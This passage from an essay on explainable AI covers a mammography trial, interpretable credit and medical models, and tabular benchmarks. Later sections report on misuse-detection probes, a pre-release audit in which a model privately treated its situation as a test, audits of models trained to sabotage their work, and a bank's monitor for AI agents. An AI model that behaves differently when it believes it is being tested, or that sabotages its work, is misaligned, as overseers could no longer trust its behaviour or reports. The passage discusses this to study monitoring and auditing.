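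The readers therefore knew how suspicious the software rated an examination and where it had marked suspicious spots, but the marks and scores did not show what made a spot suspicious.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported the final results, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers:

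| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening caught:

$$\frac{338}{338+82}=80.5\%\qquad\qquad\frac{262}{262+93}=73.8\%$$

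Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists did not recall, was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists thus found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms.

The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher than with standard reading. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported reading therefore met this limit, but the drop could be due to chance. The news service ecancer overstated the result in *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* by writing that the software "reduces" the rate by 12%.

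The two groups should have had about the same number of cancers to begin with, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in one and 355 in the other. Some of the 65 extra cancers would probably have surfaced later, and finding those early is the purpose of screening. Others might never have harmed the woman, and treating them does harm. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell the two kinds apart, and both raise the sensitivity figure. The types of cancer are reassuring, because 53 of the 76 extra cancers found at screening were invasive and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts.

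The trial is also relevant to the worry that doctors will reject what they can't understand. The gain in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have come to trust the software as they saw how the recalled women's tests turned out. If that is right, feedback built the trust that people expect explanations to build.

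The radiologists still used their own judgment. The software put 655 examinations in its highest-risk group, and the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of those women, despite the instruction to recall them unless the finding was obviously false. A radiologist can look at a marked spot and judge it for herself, whereas a loan officer who receives a risk score has nothing comparable to look at. The radiologists' role therefore affects how far the result generalizes. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the wider debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

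The MASAI trial shows that a screening programme can benefit from a black box without explanations of its scores. No group in the trial received explanations, so it can't show whether they would have helped or hurt.

### Other populations and newer software

Hernström and colleagues acknowledge that their trial, MASAI, was limited to one national programme with an unusually low recall rate, one make of mammography machine and one AI product. They didn't record race or ethnicity, although official statistics suggest that up to 35% of the target population has an immigrant background. MASAI therefore can't meet the part of Ghassemi and colleagues' standard that concerns marginalised groups.

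The same software can also give different results elsewhere. Transpara's makers had calibrated it to give each of its ten scores to about a tenth of examinations. In MASAI, version 1.7 gave the top score to 7.2%. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran the same version on 117,709 older examinations from two Norwegian centres, where it gave the top score to 10.1%. The Norwegian women were aged 50 to 69 and the centres used a different make of machine, either of which could explain the difference. A hospital that copied the Swedish rules would have to pay for more double readings than it would expect from the trial's figures.

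Unlike the aspirin molecule, software changes over time. Transpara 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before the final results for version 1.7 came out. Larsen and colleagues compared the two versions on the Norwegian examinations, which included 737 cancers found by radiologists at screening and 200 interval cancers. The newer version was better overall, with an AUC of 0.928 against 0.908. It gave the top score to 689 of the screen-detected cancers, compared with 642 for the older version.

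The improvement was uneven. Of the screen-detected cancers, 58 rose to the top score and 11 fell from it. Under MASAI's rules, only one radiologist would have read those 11 examinations. Of the interval cancers, 23 rose to the top score and 24 fell from it. Larsen and colleagues were surprised that the update had lowered the score of any screen-detected cancer. They also saw no obvious explanation in the tumours' characteristics for the rise in so many other scores.

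A supporter of proven performance can answer that new versions can be tested on stored scans, as Larsen and colleagues did. This is much quicker than a new trial, and it would catch an update that made the software clearly worse. But stored scans can't show how radiologists will respond to the new scores. The newer version also gave the top score to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled and found healthy (963 of 3,071, up from 774), and Larsen and colleagues say that the effect on recalls and false alarms remains unknown. An institution that relies on a trial therefore needs a rule for how much the software may change before the trial no longer counts. It also needs to keep monitoring results, because a good record may rest on a shortcut that later stops working.

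### Decisions with no clear outcome

Breast screening suits this position unusually well because programmes read enormous numbers of mammograms and can find out within a few years whether the radiologists were right. Further tests settle the diagnosis for women they recall, and the cancer registry records cancers later diagnosed in women they send home. The MASAI researchers could therefore count both false alarms and missed cancers.

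A bank eventually learns whether the borrowers it approved repaid their loans, but it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have, so a model that wrongly refuses thousands of people can keep an excellent record. The bank could lend to a random sample of the applicants the model would refuse, but it would lose money on some of them and might wait years for the results. Employers likewise never see how rejected candidates would have done. They also lack an agreed measure of success, because a manager's rating of an employee is much more open to dispute than a biopsy result.

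Babic and colleagues aim their argument mainly at health care, partly because medicine has long-established ways of proving that a product works without explaining it. They think the argument may extend to other fields with similar features. Lending and hiring currently have few of them, so a bank that cites proven performance usually has evidence only about the applicants it accepted.

### Reasons that a person is owed

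Even perfect evidence about outcomes would not answer the objection that people may be owed a reason for a decision about them. Some laws require one. Holm applies this objection to medicine, using an example from two other philosophers. An opaque system ranks the treatments for a patient with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate and what side effects to expect, but not why this operation is likely to work better than the alternatives. Holm thinks that doctor and patient can't properly decide together on that basis. He limits the claim to decisions that they ought to share, and accepts that in other cases validated accuracy may be enough.

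London's argument suggests a partial answer. Doctors often can't explain why one treatment works better than another, but they can tell the patient how women like her have fared with each. A well-tested model could supply that kind of evidence, and the patient could then weigh a longer life against a harder recovery by her own values. An unfaithful explanation of the ranking wouldn't give her the reason she is owed anyway.

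Proven performance is not enough when a decision determines who gets something scarce. Babic and colleagues imagine a system that predicts the extent of patients' kidney damage to decide who is eligible for a limited number of dialysis machines. A patient who doesn't get one can fairly ask what rule the hospital applied and whether it applied the same rule to everyone. The patient can't learn either from the model's success rate. For such decisions, Babic and colleagues would use a readable model from the start, accepting lower accuracy if necessary for the sake of procedural fairness.

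## The case for models that can be read directly

Babic and colleagues would reserve readable models for decisions about who gets something scarce. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants them for high-stakes decisions in general. She uses "interpretable" broadly, for any model whose form is constrained to make it useful to people or consistent with expert knowledge of the field. For example, a lender might require the predicted risk of default to rise with debt.

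She objects to post hoc explanations mainly because she thinks they can't be faithful, even if they are perfectly stable.

### Why a post hoc explanation cannot match the model everywhere

By "explanation" Rudin means a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of the black box's behaviour. Her argument goes like this:

1. If the second model matched the black box on every input, the two would be equivalent.
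2. People can read the second model, so they could use it and throw the black box away.
3. If they still need the black box, the explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere.
4. Someone with a single case can't tell whether the explanation is wrong there.

She gives the example of an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. A tenth of the explanations are then wrong, so she concludes that nobody can trust the explanations or the black box.

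That conclusion is too strong for some uses. A developer who reads 50 explanations and expects about five to be wrong can still learn a lot from a pattern in the rest. An applicant gets only one, and the average error rate may not apply to her. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants, refuses 200 of them, and has an explanation model that disagrees with the black box on 100. If the disagreements are spread evenly, 20 refused applicants get a wrong explanation. If they all fall among the refused, 100 do, which is half of them. A known error rate can be tolerable, but the bank has to measure it on the people who will act on the explanations.

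The bank could find those 100 cases by running both models on every application, but this wouldn't reveal the more serious problem of an explanation model that gives the right output for the wrong reason. Rudin imagines a black box that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in her datasets. An explanation model that used race could closely match the predictions and give a defendant's race as the reason for his, even though the black box never used race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it claimed that COMPAS, a risk score in the US justice system, depended on race.

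The argument works best against explanations that are meant to replicate the model. A Shapley value summarizes the model's outputs, and the summary can be correct even though it leaves a great deal out. Rudin would accept many such methods if they were called "summaries of predictions". A counterfactual explanation is a single claim, such as "with $5,000 less debt you would have qualified", which the bank can check by running the model. Rudin's objection to counterfactuals is that several changes might reverse a refusal, and the bank doesn't know whether this applicant would find it easier to save money or to get a better-paid job.

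### Three rules against COMPAS

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and the company that owns it keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with a model that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The model predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

- He is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
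- The person has more than three prior offences.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. That is the entire model. On the Florida data, its rates of correct and incorrect predictions were similar to those of COMPAS.

No one wrote the rules by hand. CORELS searches for the list $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f\text{ misclassifies person }i]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

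where $n$ is the number of people in the training data and the size is the number of rules. With $\lambda=0.01$, a further rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most of them, and it found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

A defendant can check these rules against his own record. A judge can see that they leave out the seriousness of the current charge, and can allow for it. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Short models also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff enter each of 130 factors wrongly 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, only $0.99^{130}$, or about 27%, of the forms will be free of errors.

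The comparison is weaker evidence against complex models than it may look. Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin believes people could read it if the company published it. So the comparison shows that a secret formula was no more accurate than a very short public one. It provides little evidence about deep networks, and it doesn't show that either model is accurate enough for decisions about someone's liberty.

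For lending, Rudin suggests a set of conditions that each lead to refusal on their own, such as a short credit history together with at least one bad past account. There might be hundreds of conditions, but the bank would only have to show an applicant one that applied to her. That would give her a true reason for the refusal, but to get the decision reversed she would need to see every condition that applied, because any that remained would still lead to refusal.

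### How to read a generalised additive model

Lenders usually want a probability instead of a yes or no. A generalised additive model, or GAM, gives one by adding up a separate contribution from each feature:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_k(x_k)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability, $\beta_0$ is a starting value, and each $f_j$ is a curve that training fits to the data. To read the model, you find the applicant's value on the horizontal axis of each curve and note the curve's height there. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) also counts scoring systems, the point tables that doctors use, as a simple kind of GAM.

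Take an applicant for whom a model gives these invented contributions:

| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.0 |
| Debt payments at 45% of income | +0.9 |
| Income of £24,000 | +0.3 |
| Five years in the same job | −0.4 |
| Total | −1.2 |

Alice's predicted chance of default is $1/(1+e^{1.2})$, or 23%. If the debt curve has a height of +0.1 at 30% of income, cutting her payments to that level would lower the total to −2.0 and the prediction to 12%. These figures are exact. The calculation uses no background sample or random draw, so her bank would get the same contributions each time it repeated it.

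The best-known modern version is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) traces to Microsoft Research. The EBM builds its curves from many small decision trees. It can also add terms for pairs of features, which a reader looks up on a grid instead of a curve.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, give an example of what reading a model can reveal. They trained an EBM to identify people who had ever had a heart attack. With the same cut-off for both sexes, it identified 89.0% of the men who had had one but only 75.4% of the women. The pair terms showed that sex affected the predictions partly through its combinations with age, general health and smoking. Over repeated runs, the gap between the sexes averaged 12.8 percentage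 points. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the gap only to 4.3 points, because other features carried some of the same information. Also adjusting the starting value for each sex reduced it to 1.0 point.

The team got almost the same result by using different cut-offs for men and women, which also worked for XGBoost, a black-box ensemble of decision trees. So they could fix the problem without a readable model, but they needed one to see directly which combinations of features were involved.

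### Why a readable model might be just as accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. Her claim is mainly about structured data, such as tables with columns for age or number of late payments, where each column has a natural meaning. She finds that when such data is carefully prepared, there is often no significant difference between complex models and much simpler ones. Many people assume that readable models are less accurate, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, describes accuracy and explainability as generally moving in opposite directions.

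One of her examples is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text trouble tickets and records of cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The large gains came from reading the results, finding errors and false assumptions in the data, and reprocessing it. The most accurate final models were simple and used meaningful features.

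Credit scoring is another example. In 2018 the scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict default and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did as well as black boxes on the data, and an additive model won a prize.

The New York example supports using readable models to improve data, but it isn't a decisive argument for deploying them, because a team could find the errors with a readable model and then train a black box on the corrected data.

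Rudin also has a theoretical reason, based on model multiplicity, to expect accurate simple models. For a finite dataset, many models usually come close to the best accuracy while making different predictions. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes functions that simpler functions can approximate well, and some of those simpler functions will be in the set too. Random forests, neural networks and other very different algorithms tend to perform about equally well on the same tabular dataset, which she takes as a sign that Rashomon sets are often large.

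This makes an accurate readable model likely but does not guarantee one for any particular dataset. When one kind of model clearly beats all the others, the group of near-best models may be small, and we have much less reason to expect it to include a readable one. Benchmarks can measure how often this happens.

### Benchmark results on tables

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data.

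The choice among readable models also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. The EBM ranked first at predicting numbers, and plain linear models were among the weakest. The EBM also had a slight lead at sorting cases into two classes, but most of the other methods overlapped so much that the researchers found no stable ranking. They advise people to train several and compare. They didn't include black boxes, so their study can't show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by choosing a readable model.

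TabArena, a public leaderboard, does include both. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 datasets and kept the 51 that they judged to be realistic prediction tasks of small to medium size. The leaderboard also covers tabular foundation models, which are neural networks that their developers train in advance on a very large number of tables. Such a model takes a new table as input and makes predictions without further training. *TabAbax* (2026) gives results for 99 methods as of November 2026, including these:

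| Method | Kind of model | Elo rating | How much lower the best method's error is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 4% |
| LimiX-2 | Foundation model | 1,948 | 3% |
| XGBoost, tuned | Ensemble of trees | 1,336 | 18% |
| EBM, tuned | Readable | 1,220 | 21% |
| Linear model, tuned | Readable | 949 | 35% |

Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, and a gap of 400 points means the higher-rated method should win ten times for every loss. By that formula, XGBoost should beat the EBM on about two datasets in three, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on nearly all of them. The last column, as *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines it, shows how far the best method's error on each dataset is below that of the method in the row, averaged over the datasets.

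If error is the distance from a perfect AUC of 1, an EBM with an AUC of 0.80 has an error of 0.20. An error 21% lower would be 0.158, or an AUC of about 0.84. XGBoost would have an AUC of around 0.81. This conversion is rough because the percentages are averages over very different datasets. The EBM is therefore close in AUC to the kind of black box Rudin was writing about, and most of the gap is between it and models that didn't exist then. *TabTune* (2025) reported that foundation models led tree ensembles by 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy, and stronger foundation models have appeared since.

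The leaderboard measures performance on fixed datasets, so it leaves out any gain from reading a model and correcting the data. It also covers only tasks where a random split into training and test data makes sense, so a lender whose applicants change from year to year would need a different test.

On a single dataset the cost can be close to zero. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten models on survey answers from 442,067 Americans, 5.7% of whom reported a past heart attack:

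| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.8440 |
| CatBoost (ensemble of trees) | 0.8439 |
| EBM | 0.8430 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8405 |

The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor. The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model. Earlier studies of this survey reported an AUC of about 0.89, but their features included a past diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, which often follow a heart attack and so reveal the outcome. Removing those two features lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models. This fits Rudin's experience in New York. However, the comparison didn't include the current leaders on TabArena, which might have detected something the other models missed.

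Developers are also trying to make newer kinds of model readable. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network for tables that matched XGBoost on two datasets and did slightly worse on three. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes an earlier system, GAMformer, a foundation model that produces GAM curves for each new table.

A bank therefore has to train both kinds of model on its own data to find out how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by using a readable one. Rudin proposes that any organisation introducing a black box be required to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. She also considers a stronger rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, would forbid a black box whenever a readable model performs equally well. The stronger rule would leave open what to do when the readable model is somewhat worse.

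### Images and language

A short rule about pixels would not help a radiologist, because a list of pixels has no natural meaning. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages for images and that readability is harder to define for them. She proposes models that explain a picture the way experts do to each other, by pointing to parts of it and comparing them with familiar examples.

The networks that she and her colleagues built do this with prototypes, which are parts of training images that the network selects as typical of a class. To classify a photograph of a bird, the network does the following:

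1. It compares parts of the photograph with its prototypes, for example the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow.
2. It gives each comparison a similarity score.
3. It adds up the weighted scores for each species and picks the species with the highest total.

The comparisons are part of the calculation, so they are not post hoc explanations. Rudin reported that these networks were harder to train but about as accurate as the black boxes her group had derived them from. Image models have changed a great deal since, so a hospital can't use that result to judge how much harder to train or less accurate a readable model would be today. The networks are only partly readable. A person can see that the network matched one throat to another, but the network learned its own measure of similarity, so the match might depend on colour, texture or lighting.

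*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from the developer Guide Labs. The team first labelled more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text with concepts from a library of over 33,000. They then built a model that estimates how strongly each concept is present and adds up the concepts' contributions to the score of every candidate word. Users can see how much a concept contributed to an output and turn that concept up or down without retraining the model.

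Making a model readable seems to reduce its performance only modestly. In tests that covered a thousandfold range of computing power, adding the concepts made the model slightly worse, and the difference did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. That extra computing power, rather than readability, could account for some or all of the gap. The comparison also did not include the strongest models available.

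Steerling-8B is much less readable than a GAM. The final sum is exact, but a large neural network computes how strongly each concept is present, and nobody can follow that computation. Part of each prediction also bypasses the named concepts. If the model gives a patient bad advice, its developers may find that a particular concept contributed to the answer but not know why that concept was active.

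### Objections and Rudin's replies

The same difficulty can arise with tabular data. Suppose one term in a bank's GAM is a score that the bank buys from another company. The applicant can see that the score added 0.8 to her total, but not how the company calculated the score. Features that the modeller constructs can be just as obscure. One method that Billa and colleagues tested gains accuracy by adding powers and products of the original features, but they note that the resulting formulas take much more effort to understand.

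Rudin's claim assumes meaningful features, and she wants experts in the field to help construct them. She accepts that this takes time and skill, but thinks a flawed model is worse when the stakes are high. She also favours short models for tabular data, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. The benchmark results are in some tension with this, since the heart-attack EBM had 37 features as well as its pair terms. A person could check any one term but couldn't take in the whole model. Billa and colleagues found that an algorithm that searches for the best small decision tree produced much smaller trees than the standard method with similar accuracy, but took up to 100 times as long to train.

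The Financial Conduct Authority's experiment with exact credit rules suggests that people may also misread a model that is simple enough to read. With a GAM, they may mistake a curve for a causal effect. If the curve for job tenure falls, a longer tenure would lower the applicant's score, but staying in her job wouldn't necessarily make her more likely to repay, because people who stay may differ in other ways. Rudin herself warns that a feature's importance in a predictive model doesn't reflect cause and effect.

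Her argument shows that a readable model's reasons are true of the model, but not that people will use them well. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) thinks opacity is a problem in medicine insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the data it came from, or to help clinicians and models make good decisions together. By that standard, a hospital should ask whether a readable model improves its doctors' decisions. Grote still considers readable design the most promising of the three strategies he compares, ahead of post hoc explanation and of relying on a model's record.

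The last objection uses Rudin's own point about model multiplicity against her. If many simple models are about equally accurate, a small change in the training data can lead an algorithm to choose a completely different one. Critics often say this about decision trees. Rudin replies that linear models have the same problem when features are strongly correlated. She regards having many equally accurate models as an advantage, because an expert can choose the one that makes the most sense. She acknowledges that not everyone in the field agrees.

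That reply suits the people who build the model better than the people it is used to assess. If a bank used a model that can be read directly, the reasons it gave a refused applicant would still depend on which of several good models it had chosen, and retraining could change them. But they would be the actual reasons for the refusal, and they would stay the same for as long as the bank kept the model.

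## The case for limited, tested uses

Readable models can't yet replace every black box, especially for images and language. An institution that keeps its black box can still use an explanation method for something more modest than faithfully explaining every prediction. It can choose one specific task, test whether the method does it well enough, and use the method for nothing else.

Supporters of limited use agree that people should withhold an explanation method until it passes a test, and add that some methods have already passed for some jobs. A method can be good enough for one job and not for another, just as a bathroom scale is accurate enough for following a diet but not for weighing out a drug.

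### A defence from medicine

Cinà and colleagues defend explanation methods in health care by answering seven criticisms of them. (Cinà worked part-time during the research for Pacmed, a company that makes AI software for hospitals.)

They respond to the criticism that the methods are unreliable by arguing that every technology fails in some ways and can still be useful if people know how it fails and what to do about it. For example, SHAP can go wrong when it runs the model on cases unlike any in the training data, so they recommend excluding such cases from the calculation. They also cite work that estimates the uncertainty in each Shapley value.

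This answer works for developers, who can check a suspicious score, but Alice can't check hers. A margin of uncertainty on each score would help her more than general awareness, since overlapping margins would show that the method couldn't reliably rank her savings above her checking account.

Another criticism is that explanations have no ground truth to check them against. Cinà and colleagues concede that this is a barrier and propose more research with users and better benchmarks. I don't think this answers the criticism. Asking users can establish that an explanation is plausible or useful, but the missing ground truth concerns whether it is faithful to the model.

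An interpretability method is easier to test when its purpose is limited. If developers use LIME to find shortcuts, a tester can plant shortcuts in some models and count how many the developers find. Ribeiro and colleagues planted one by training a classifier to recognize wolves by the snow behind them. The tester knows which models have planted shortcuts, so the test doesn't require knowing whether each explanation is correct.

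The third criticism is that clinical trials are the proper test of a medical device, so explanations are irrelevant. Cinà and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because regulators can demand a thorough evaluation and consider explanations separately. Their reply is right, but it doesn't show that an explanation adds anything to a device that has passed its trial.

Their stronger argument is that trials are slow and expensive, and most drugs that enter them fail, so it makes sense to weed out bad models first. Developers can use explanations to spot a model that relies on something clinically absurd. Doctors have been wrong about what is plausible before, as they were about radical mastectomy, so a developer who drops every odd-looking model will lose some good ones. But losing a promising model does less harm than a misleading explanation at the bedside, which can keep a patient from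 getting the right treatment.

Cinà and colleagues also want explanations used in patient care for some kinds of data. They concede the objection to highlighted scans, but think health records are different. Body mass index and glucose mean the same thing to everyone, so a doctor can consider whether they are sensible reasons for the prediction. She still can't tell from the explanation whether the model actually relied on them, so this use would need its own test.

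One proposal for regulation would let developers choose an explanation method but require them to justify their choice. Under the limited-use position, developers would have to specify the task in that justification and report how well the method performed on it.

### Who uses explanations in practice

Early deployments mostly fitted this position. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020). They found that most deployed explanations served machine-learning engineers debugging models, not the people affected by the predictions.

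Explanation methods have since become routine in finance. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 81% of the British financial firms that used AI applied some explanation method, most often feature importance or Shapley values. The figure does not show who sees the explanations or whether anyone tested the methods for those readers.

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) recommends treating explanations of language models as "diagnostic aids". On a small model that labels sentences as positive or negative, SHAP's scores varied noticeably between runs, while integrated gradients gave steadier scores. Kancharla used only one model and judged the explanations largely by eye, so the evidence is thin. AI developers now have larger and better-measured deployments, most of which use a different tool.

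### Probes that flag misuse

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. To build a probe that detects requests for help with a cyberattack, a developer does the following:

1. Collect harmful and harmless requests and label them.
2. Run the language model on each request and save the activations from a chosen layer.
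3. Train a classifier to predict the labels from the activations.
4. Choose the score above which the system will raise a flag.

The simplest kind is a linear probe:

$$p=\sigma(w^{\top}h+b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of learned weights, $b$ is a starting value, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. This is logistic regression, a method lenders have long used, except that the features are activations instead of income and debt. A person can read the weights but does not know what most of the activations represent.

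Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe work at Google DeepMind that informed the misuse probes now running in Google's Gemini models. Their chosen design, which is somewhat more elaborate than a linear probe, gave these results on labelled test requests:

| Kind of request | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | False alarm | 0.7% |
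| Harmless security questions that resemble attacks | False alarm | 6.71% |
| Short requests for help with an attack | Missed | 8.58% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model asked to judge the same requests, missed the same share of attacks as the probe and cost more than 10,000 times as much to run.

The team also made its tolerance for errors explicit when it chose the score that triggers a flag. A false alarm on an ordinary request counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a security question that resembles an attack. Anyone who disagrees with those weights can choose others.

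When attacks are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most flags wrong. Suppose that 1,000 of every million requests are attacks (an invented figure). The probe would catch about 914 of them and wrongly flag about 6,990 ordinary requests, so only about one flag in nine would be right. The probe is therefore poorly suited to making final decisions but useful as a first filter. Kramár and colleagues tested a probe that passed its uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than the probe or the model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

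Anthropic has also put a probe into production. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses a linear probe as its first stage and a larger set of classifiers as its second. Its developers measured the refusal rate during the first week on live traffic. This rate is easy to collect, but working out how many of the refusals were mistakes requires labels.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built at the developer Reflection AI for a language model called Beam. The researchers divided recorded sessions into chunks that each contained one request, action or explanation. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that read the text.

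Another language model supplied the labels by answering a fixed series of questions about each chunk. If its answers didn't give a clear verdict, the chunk stayed unlabelled. So the 93.1% measures agreement with that model only on chunks where it reached a clear verdict. Borderline cases, where a security professional's work looks much like a criminal's, are probably under-represented.

None of these figures measures whether an explanation is right, because a probe doesn't give one. It outputs a score, which could depend on the intent behind a request or on wording that happens to be common in the harmful examples. Probes have been easier to validate than heat maps because they output only a score, which developers can check against labels as they would for any other classifier. Probes are a success for the limited-use position, but they don't provide the reasons that Alice and the radiologist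 wanted.

### Reading a model before release

Auditors who examine a new language model before its release want reasons for its behavior. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used in auditing its model Claude Opus 4.6. One language model turns a list of activations into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

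In the audit, some descriptions indicated that the model was treating its situation as a test, although its written output didn't mention this. That matters because a model may behave well during a test and differently afterwards. On a benchmark for investigating a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, AI agents did better with the tool than without it.

The benchmark measures usefulness for finding a known fault, not whether any particular sentence in a description is true. Training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and a false sentence could survive if the rest of the text was enough to rebuild the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings from the audit with independent methods. When descriptions are used as leads in this way, a wrong one mainly wastes the auditors' time.

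People also need to follow up on leads. *Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), from the monthly research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*, describes a test of pre-release audits on models that researchers had trained to sabotage their work. The audits caught the models whose sabotage was overt, but automated agents alone missed subtler sabotage, and people had to read the transcripts.

### A bank's monitor for AI agents

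In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), both analysts at Barclays, try to combine probes, whose errors can be measured, with reasons an auditor can read. Their method monitors AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and can use tools such as a market-data search or a trading system. Before each step, one probe predicts whether the agent needs a tool, and another predicts whether the next tool action carries low, medium or high risk. A bank could then let the action proceed, send it to a person for review or block it.

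The reasons are supposed to come from a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into a much larger set of features, most of them at zero for any given text:

$$z=\phi(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}})\qquad\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The left-hand formula turns the activations $h$ into features $z$, and the right-hand one uses the features to approximate the original activations as $\hat h$. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make the approximation close while keeping few features active. The function $\phi$ helps set the other features to zero. A language model then writes a short label for each feature, based on the texts that activate it most strongly. Tatsat and Shater train their probes on these features, so that a warning can come with a list of labels.

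They tested the method on two open models, and also trained plain probes directly on the activations for comparison. The table gives the share of correct predictions, first on held-back cases from the source of the training data and then on a different benchmark without retraining:

| Prediction and model | Plain probe, same source | Sparse features, same source | Plain probe, new benchmark | Sparse features, new benchmark |
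|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, GPT-OSS 20B | 81.8% | 75.3% | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| Tool needed, Gemma 3 27B | 81.0% | 71.4% | 81.9% | 77.7% |
| Risk level, GPT-OSS 20B | 94.0% | 90.3% | 52.2% | 46.6% |
| Risk level, Gemma 3 27B | 96.3% | 88.5% | 52.9% | 43.7% |

The probe's 90.3% accuracy on risk is only 1.5 points higher than a program would get by always answering "low", because 876 of the 987 tool actions in that test were low-risk. The probe recognised 49 of the 69 high-risk actions. The risk labels are also rough, because Tatsat and Shater assigned them by groups of keywords, counting searches as low-risk and sending an email as high-risk.

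On the new benchmark, the risk probe was wrong about half the time. In one trading example, it rated all five steps high-risk. The answer key lists placing an order as high-risk, but looking up the order's details and checking the account as low-risk.

Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that plain probes predict better on data like the training data. They prefer sparse features because an auditor can inspect them. But they didn't test whether the labels help auditors find more faults, and some of the labels are hard to use. For Gemma, the main features behind the risk predictions concerned passwords and logins, which makes sense. For GPT-OSS, they included "motivation / overcoming challenges", which would be little help to a compliance officer who had to explain a blocked payment.

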